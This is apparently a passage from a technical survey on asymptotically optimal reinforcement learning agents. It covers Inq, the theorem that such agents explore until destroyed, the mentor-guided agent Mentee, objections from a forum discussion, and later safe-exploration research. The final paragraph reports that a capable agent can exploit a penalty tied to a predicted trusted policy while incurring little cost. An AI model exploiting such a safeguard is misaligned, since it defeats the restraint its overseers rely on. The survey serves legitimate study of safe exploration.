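Fixing all the random draws in advance would undo this, although the agent would take the same actions and receive the same rewards. Its value just before a run of three "downs" would then be about 0.14 below the best, because the run would be certain to happen. The strong standard averages over draws that have not yet happened, so it does not count losses that do occur if they were improbable enough just beforehand. A strongly optimal stochastic agent can still go on forever making experiments that reduce its reward.

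### Inq

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) answered the question in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* with an agent called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Inq's value approaches the best possible value with probability 1 in any computable random environment, for any bounded horizon.

Like BayesExp, Inq looks for plans that would teach it a lot. An expedition of length $m$ is a plan that says what to do for $m$ steps, whatever the agent observes along the way. For each $m$, Inq works out the expedition with the largest expected information gain, $V^{\mathrm{IG}}$. It considers the expedition that would start now and also those that it could have started $k$ steps ago, for every $k < m$. It takes the next action of each of these expeditions with probability

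$$\rho = \min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\ \eta\,V^{\mathrm{IG}}\right\},$$

where $\eta$ is a constant that sets how eagerly it explores. The rest of the time, it takes the action that is best according to its current probabilities. The first term keeps the total probability from exceeding 1. There are $m$ possible starting times for each length, so expeditions of length $m$ get at most $1/(m(m+1))$ in total, and these limits add up to 1 over all lengths.

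Inq makes a new decision at every step. The probability that it completes an expedition of length $m$ by randomly choosing it every time is $\rho^m$. Cohen and colleagues accept this inefficiency because the value of an agent locked into long expeditions would infinitely often drop sharply, as happens to Thompson sampling on the side path. Even halfway through an expedition, Inq will probably return to its best-looking policy at the next step, so its value stays close to the best. Its options at each step include expeditions that began earlier, which gives it some chance of finishing them.

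The proof that exploration fades away starts from the fact that the agent's total expected information gain cannot exceed the entropy of its prior. This entropy is the prior-weighted average of $\log(1/w(\nu))$ over all environments $\nu$, where $w(\nu)$ is the prior probability of $\nu$. To make the entropy finite, Cohen and colleagues used a prior proportional to $2^{-(1+\varepsilon)K(\nu)}$ for some small positive $\varepsilon$, which favors simple environments slightly more than AIXI's prior does.

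Inq completes the best expedition of length $m$ with probability at least $\rho^m$, and the expedition's expected information gain is at least $\rho/\eta$. From each starting point, it can therefore expect to gain at least $\rho^{m+1}/\eta$. Adding these gains over Inq's lifetime, with $\mu$ as the true environment, gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\rho_t^{\,m+1}\right] \le \frac{m\,\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\mu)},$$

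where $\rho_t$ is the exploration probability at step $t$ and $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$ is the entropy. Since the sum is finite, $\rho_t$ must go to zero. For example, with two equally likely environments and $\eta = 1$, the right side is about 1.39 for expeditions of one step. The probability of starting one can therefore be 10% or more at an average of no more than 139 steps in Inq's whole life.

The exploration probability can fall to zero only if the expected information gain does too, because the other term in the minimum is constant. So eventually even the most informative plan of length $m$ is expected to yield almost no new information. The probability Inq assigns to the true environment stays above some positive number, so its predictions for every plan of that length must be close to the truth. Inq can then choose a nearly optimal policy, which it almost always follows.

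Inq returns quickly to simple experiments. With $\eta = 1$, it would probably test the doubtful lever again within 100 steps of the failure at step 100. It is much less likely to choose a long experiment at every step needed to finish it. For an expedition of 22 steps, which covers 90% of the discount weight at a factor of 0.9, $\rho$ is at most 1 in 11,132, and the chance of choosing it 22 times in a row is at most about 1 in $10^{89}$. Inq may sometimes take the right actions for other reasons, but the theorem doesn't give a stronger guarantee or a rate of convergence.

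Cohen and colleagues also tested an approximate version of Inq in grid-worlds, where the agent moves between squares looking for one that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. They compared it with BayesExp and Thompson sampling over 50 simulations, with a discount factor of 0.99, a planning horizon of 6 steps and 600 random samples to estimate the value of each plan. The three agents did about equally well on a 10 × 10 grid. On a 20 × 20 grid, Inq did about as well as BayesExp and better than Thompson sampling.

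According to the paper, the likely reason is that Thompson sampling moves at random when the reward in its sampled environment is too far away to plan for, while the other two agents always have a reason to visit new squares. That would be a weakness of short planning more than of Thompson sampling, since planning six steps ahead covers only about 6% of the discount weight when the discount factor is 0.99. The experiment shows that seeking information is a practical way to explore when the class of environments is small, but it doesn't test strong optimality. The paper calls both rival agents weakly optimal, although Leike and colleagues had proved only that Thompson sampling converges in mean and left open whether it is weakly optimal.

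### The 2011 questions after eight years

BayesExp settled two of the six open questions. It is an AIXI-like agent with added exploration that is weakly optimal in random environments. Together with another theorem in Lattimore's thesis, it also settled which discount functions allow weak optimality for deterministic policies. As Leike restates that theorem, a deterministic policy can be weakly optimal only if the effective horizon grows more slowly than time. BayesExp shows that this condition is also sufficient, at least when the horizon never shrinks. The discount weights $e^{-\sqrt{k}}/\sqrt{k}$, for example, meet both conditions. The horizon that carries 90% of the remaining weight is about 51 steps at step 100 and about 4,600 at step one million, so it keeps growing but is a shrinking fraction of the time elapsed.

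Cohen and colleagues note that a simple change to the 2011 argument answers the question about random numbers by showing that no program can be strongly optimal, even if it uses them. One such change uses an environment that calculates the probabilities of the program's two possible actions and gives a reward of 1 for the less likely action and 0 for the other. The program's expected reward is then at most 1/2 per step, while an informed agent gets 1. Since the gap is at least 1/2 at every step, this also rules out weak optimality.

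Leike's thesis gives a weakly optimal agent that, unlike AIXI, is limit computable. This means that a program can make a series of guesses at each action that eventually settles on the right one, although there may be no way to tell when it has.

Lattimore and Hutter had also called for other formal measures of optimality and intelligence. Leike examined eight definitions of optimality and found that only asymptotic optimality is both objective and nontrivial in this setting. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure, which averages an agent's value over environments, depends so heavily on the prior that AIXI scores close to zero under some priors.

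Inq's predictions become accurate for plans of any fixed length, but if its horizon keeps growing, it may have to predict further ahead before it has learned to do so accurately. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspected that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in every computable environment, but they left the question open.

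## Why guaranteed optimality makes exploration dangerous, 2020 to 2026

Lattimore and Hutter acknowledged in 2011 that an agent could meet their definitions of optimality after leading itself into an extremely bad, inescapable "hell" state. It would count as optimal from then on because even a fully informed agent could do no better there. They thought this problem was unavoidable for learning algorithms in worlds with traps, including the algorithms then popular for finite Markov decision processes. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that an agent that destroys itself at the first step and receives a reward of 0 ever after is strongly asymptotically optimal, though not very useful. They kept the standard because no agent can guarantee bounded regret across many worlds with different traps, but an agent can still be expected to do as well as possible from wherever it ends up.

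According to both remarks, optimality permits disaster. Cohen, Catt and Hutter then proved that optimality comes close to requiring it, in a paper first released in 2020 and published in a journal in 2021. Under one assumption about the true environment, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, eventually either be destroyed or become unable to cause its own destruction.

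### What the theorem assumes

The condition on the true environment $\mu$ is the No Heaven Assumption. It requires that the agent's value stay below the maximum by some margin in the long run:

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) < 1 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

The margin can be arbitrarily small. A grid-world whose only source of reward gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 easily meets the condition, since no policy can have a value above 0.75. The assumption is needed because an agent that already receives nearly the maximum reward has no reason to try anything else.

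The theorem concerns events, which are sets of infinite histories, such as all the histories in which the agent is destroyed. It also uses contexts, which are sets of finite histories that a program can recognise, such as "the robot is standing at the edge of a cliff". An event is accessible infinitely often if there are a context, a computable policy, a number of steps $k$ and a probability $\varepsilon > 0$ such that

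- the context keeps recurring for ever, and
- whenever the agent follows that policy for $k$ steps from that context, the event happens with probability at least $\varepsilon$.

For a robot that keeps returning to the edge, destruction is accessible infinitely often. The policy is "step forward", $k$ is 1, and $\varepsilon$ is the chance that the fall destroys the robot.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter deliberately left "destruction" undefined. It could mean that all future rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. A person at a computer terminal could even read the history and decide whether the agent seems to have been destroyed. That person's answers follow a probability distribution, so the set of histories they would judge to be destruction has a formal definition, even if nobody could write it down. The theorem holds for every event, so it holds under any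 of these definitions.

### One more try

The proof depends on what Cohen, Catt and Hutter call the Try Everything Lemma. For any context that occurs infinitely often, any deterministic computable policy and any number of steps $m$, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, follow that policy for $m$ steps in a row from that context infinitely often.

Suppose the robot earns 1/2 per step by working, and has stepped off the edge four times and survived. There is a computable world that behaves exactly like the true one until the fifth step off the edge, and then gives a reward of 1 for ever. If the robot never steps off again, it cannot tell the two worlds apart. In the second world, an informed agent standing at the edge has a value of 1, while the robot has about 1/2. This gap reappears every time the robot returns to the edge, so the robot fails the strong standard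 in a world where the standard requires it to succeed. To meet the standard, it must therefore step off a fifth time and, by the same argument, a sixth time and every later time.

The argument extends to longer sequences by induction. If the robot carries out the first $m-1$ steps of a plan infinitely often but completes the plan only $n$ times, it is infinitely often one step away from the $(n+1)$th completion. In some computable world, that completion brings maximal reward forever, so the gap again fails to close. The proof works under any discount function because it measures the gap at the last step of the plan, where the reward is one action away.

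This argument is close to the one Lattimore and Hutter used in 2011, in which a second world changed after the agent had stopped experimenting. They used it to show that deterministic agents cannot be strongly optimal. The newer argument establishes what an agent must do to succeed, which was already known to be possible for a stochastic agent, Inq.

If destruction is accessible infinitely often, the agent will follow the fatal policy for $k$ steps infinitely often. Each separate attempt multiplies its chance of survival by at most $1-\varepsilon$, and the product of infinitely many such factors is zero. For example, if each step off the edge has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the robot, the robot has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000. So for any event, with probability 1, either the event happens or it is accessible only finitely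 many times.

A weaker version of the theorem holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, but it requires the dangerous context to occur regularly, meaning that the share of time steps at which it occurs does not fall to zero. A weakly optimal robot that stands at the edge once in every thousand steps will keep stepping off until a fall destroys it. If it stands there only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the weaker theorem does not apply, because weak asymptotic optimality allows an agent to pass up an opportunity that rare.

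BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq all try everything in this sense, and they do so even where a heaven is within reach.

### Destroyed or incapacitated

An agent can escape destruction only if destruction becomes inaccessible. A guard rail along a cliff would not be enough. Removing the rail and then stepping off is also a computable policy, so the agent will eventually carry it out. For the agent to stay safe, the rails would have to take longer and longer to remove, the falls would have to become less and less likely to harm it, or it would have to lose the ability to get near the edge. An agent with ordinary powers in an ordinary world can nearly always find some way to destroy itself. If it has permanently lost every such way, it has probably lost most of its other powers too, which is why Cohen, Catt and Hutter call it incapacitated.

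They acknowledge that the word will not always fit. An agent might arrange for a second machine to run a copy of it whenever the first one fails, and on some theories of personal identity it would then survive the loss of the original. Destruction could also become inaccessible for some esoteric reason unrelated to weakness. But the theorem also applies to the event "the agent deletes its last copy", so the agent either does that or loses the means to do it.

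The theorem does not specify when any of this happens. Suppose an agent steps off the edge at step $t$ with probability $1/t$, which is enough to make it do so infinitely often. If each fall has a 10% chance of being fatal, the agent has a 50% chance of being destroyed by about step 530. If the risk is 1 in 1,000, the chance of destruction reaches 50% only at around step $10^{300}$. The theorem applies equally to both cases, though only the first would be a practical concern.

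Cohen, Catt and Hutter present the theorem as a fundamental negative result for safe exploration, the study of how agents can learn without causing serious harm. They knew of no other significant negative result in the field. Researchers already knew that agents designed for low regret in ergodic worlds fall into traps if the world has them. The theorem is surprising because asymptotic optimality is a far less demanding standard, under which past losses don't count, and it still dooms the agent.

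As a child, one of the three authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, as an asymptotically optimal agent would have had to, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous every day.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Existing approaches to safe exploration include penalising risk, practising in simulation, copying an expert and taking only actions that can probably be undone. Cohen, Catt and Hutter used a version of asking for help. Their agent, Mentee, explores only by letting a mentor choose the action. At all other steps, it takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current probabilities. The mentor could be a person or an existing program that people trust, and need not be close to optimal.

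Mentee keeps probabilities over environments, as Inq does, and also over policies that the mentor might be following. It updates the second set only when the mentor acts. At step $t$ it defers to the mentor with probability

$$\beta_t = \sum_{m=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)} \sum_{\substack{0\le k<m\\ k\le t}} \min\left\{\frac{\eta\,G_{m,k}}{m},\ 1\right\},$$

where $G_{m,k}$ is the information that Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain from $m$ steps of the mentor's choices. With $\eta = 1$, for example, a single step under the mentor that promises an information gain of 0.1 adds 0.05 to the probability of asking. The formula resembles Inq's, but Inq looks for the most informative plan of all, which may be a lethal one, while Mentee counts only what it could learn from plans the mentor would actually follow.

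Two guarantees hold with probability 1 if the effective horizon is bounded, the true environment and the mentor's policy are among the candidates, and the priors have finite entropy. The first is that $\beta_t$ goes to zero, so Mentee needs less and less help. The second is that its value is eventually at least as high as the mentor's:

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\left[V^{\pi^M}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi^h}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\right] \ge 0,$$

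where $\pi^M$ is Mentee's policy and $\pi^h$ the mentor's. Always deferring would achieve the second guarantee trivially, but it would use up the mentor's time and rule out doing better than the mentor.

As in the proof for Inq, the expected information gain must fade, though here it is the gain from watching the mentor. Mentee's predictions about the mentor's policy and its own then approach the truth. If Mentee were earning less than the mentor would, it would recognize this and change its policy.

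In the earlier example with two levers, the steady lever always pays 1/2, and the doubtful one pays 1 from step 500 onwards. A mentor who pulls the doubtful lever a tenth of the time then earns 0.55 per step on average. Mentee has to match that, which it can't do with the steady lever alone, so it must at some point learn that the doubtful lever pays more. It then pulls that lever every time and earns nearly twice as much as the mentor. If the mentor never pulls the doubtful lever, Mentee may never learn that it pays more, and would then keep earning 1/2 per step.

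Mentee has no guarantee of safety when it chooses its own actions. Cohen, Catt and Hutter say that it might generalise badly from its experience and be destroyed while trying to collect reward. The second guarantee does not rule this out, even in the limit. It compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over from Mentee's present position, and a mentor who takes over inside a trap can't do better than Mentee. The 2011 remark about hell therefore applies to Mentee too.

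They tested an approximate version of Mentee in a 10 × 10 grid. Each cell had a 0.2 chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 at every step from then on, and the same chance of containing a dispenser, which gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The dispensers were at least five moves from the start. An agent that blindly enters ten new cells has about an 11% chance of missing every trap. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq explored until they fell into traps. Over 20 runs, Mentee had a higher average reward than those three agents and the mentor, while deferring to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps.

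The averages exaggerate the differences in skill, because a single run that ends in a trap early lowers the mean of 20 runs by about 1.5 per step, twice what the best possible run could earn. Also, only Mentee had access to someone who knew where the traps were. The comparison with the mentor is more informative. Mentee learned what it needed from about one step in fifteen and used that knowledge better than the mentor, which wandered away from the dispensers it found.

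Cohen, Catt and Hutter acknowledge that a mentor who can spot dangerous actions as they come up and block them would be a better safeguard, because it interferes less with an agent that is otherwise doing well. But they doubt that a mentor can always do this. A person may never carry out a lethal sequence of actions simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and may not recognise it when an agent begins it.

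### Objections and replies

Michael Cohen announced the work in a forum post, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. He summed up his view of exploration there as "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." He thought someone trusted should explore for the agent instead.

One commenter asked why the paper ended by calling for more theory on "parenting" artificial agents instead of recommending Bayes-optimal agents, which stop exploring once the risk seems too great. Cohen replied that the simplest form of parenting already includes a Bayes-optimal agent. How much such an agent explores depends entirely on its prior, and almost any policy is Bayes-optimal under some prior. A Bayesian agent balances learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal one, but nothing guarantees that the balance is right. A parent can steer it towards situations where the trade-off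 is less severe. This seems right, though Mentee depends on its prior in the same way whenever it acts for itself.

Another commenter suspected that the danger came from taking absurd worlds seriously. The commenter argued that the proof relies on worlds in which jumping off a cliff for the fifth time brings bliss. A sensible agent knows that the laws of physics will not change tomorrow, the commenter said, and so could act optimally without all that exploration. Cohen agreed that an optimal policy exists for the true world and that an agent could follow it, but replied that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. He compared giving up knowledge to slowing down science in certain areas.

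The objection defeats the lemma, which fails if the class of worlds excludes those where another try is rewarded. But it doesn't remove the danger, as two ordinary worlds show. In both, an agent earns 1/2 per step and has a button it has never pressed. In the first world, pressing the button brings a reward of 1 per step for ever, and in the second it destroys the agent. The worlds look identical until the agent presses the button. If it never does, it falls short by 1/2 per step for ever in the first world, so any agent that is asymptotically optimal in both must press it in both. A Bayesian agent would press it only if it thought the first world more likely than the second.

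Rohin Shah, who writes the Alignment Newsletter, agreed in the same discussion that an agent can avoid every violation of a safety rule while learning only if it has help from a mentor who already follows the rule. But he thought that some exploration is safe. People try unfamiliar foods without knowing whether they will like them, because they are confident that the food will not kill them. An agent with a good model of its world could likewise explore where it is unsure of the reward but sure that no permanent harm will follow. It would have to learn that model first, and the theorem concerns what can happen while it is learning.

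Another commenter asked what guarantee weaker than asymptotic optimality would still be useful, without falling back on maximising expected reward. Cohen had no good answer beyond the theorem about matching the mentor. The commenter suggested comparing an agent with the best strategy in a restricted class, such as strategies too simple to encode the one perfect answer, but could not find a class that worked.

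### Later work on irreversible mistakes

Before Mentee, Vanessa Kosoy had proved a stronger result for a narrower setting in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019). As Cohen, Catt and Hutter describe it, her agent can see the current state of a world with finitely many states, and takes an action in a state only if it has already seen the mentor take that action there. If the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action, the agent's regret is finite. An agent that fell into a trap could not meet this standard, though it can meet the asymptotic standards. The method requires states to recur. In a general computable environment every history is new, so the agent would never have seen the mentor act after the same history.

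Cohen and Hutter addressed the problem of Mentee's unsupervised steps in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their pessimistic agent judges each plan by its expected reward in the worst of the worlds it still finds plausible, and it can defer to a mentor. In the example above, Mentee would press the button if it thought the good world more likely, whereas the pessimistic agent would press it only once it no longer found the bad world plausible. Given an assumption about the agent's class of models, Cohen and Hutter proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event of a kind that has not happened before. Its value still reaches the mentor's, and it asks for help less and less. However, it may never press a good button if the mentor never does.

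In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda dropped reward. Their agent only imitates a demonstrator, and asks for another demonstration when it is unsure what the demonstrator would do. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, they can bound its probability with the imitator in charge. The bound covers the imitator's own actions as well as the demonstrator's, but the agent can no longer aim to do better than the demonstrator.

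A common way to restrain a reward-seeking agent is to penalise it for departing from a trusted policy. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2025), Cohen, Hutter and colleagues showed that this penalty becomes unreliable when the trusted policy is itself a Bayesian prediction of what a person would do. In situations the person has never faced, such a predictor has to assign some probability to strange behaviour, and a capable agent can exploit that while incurring little penalty.
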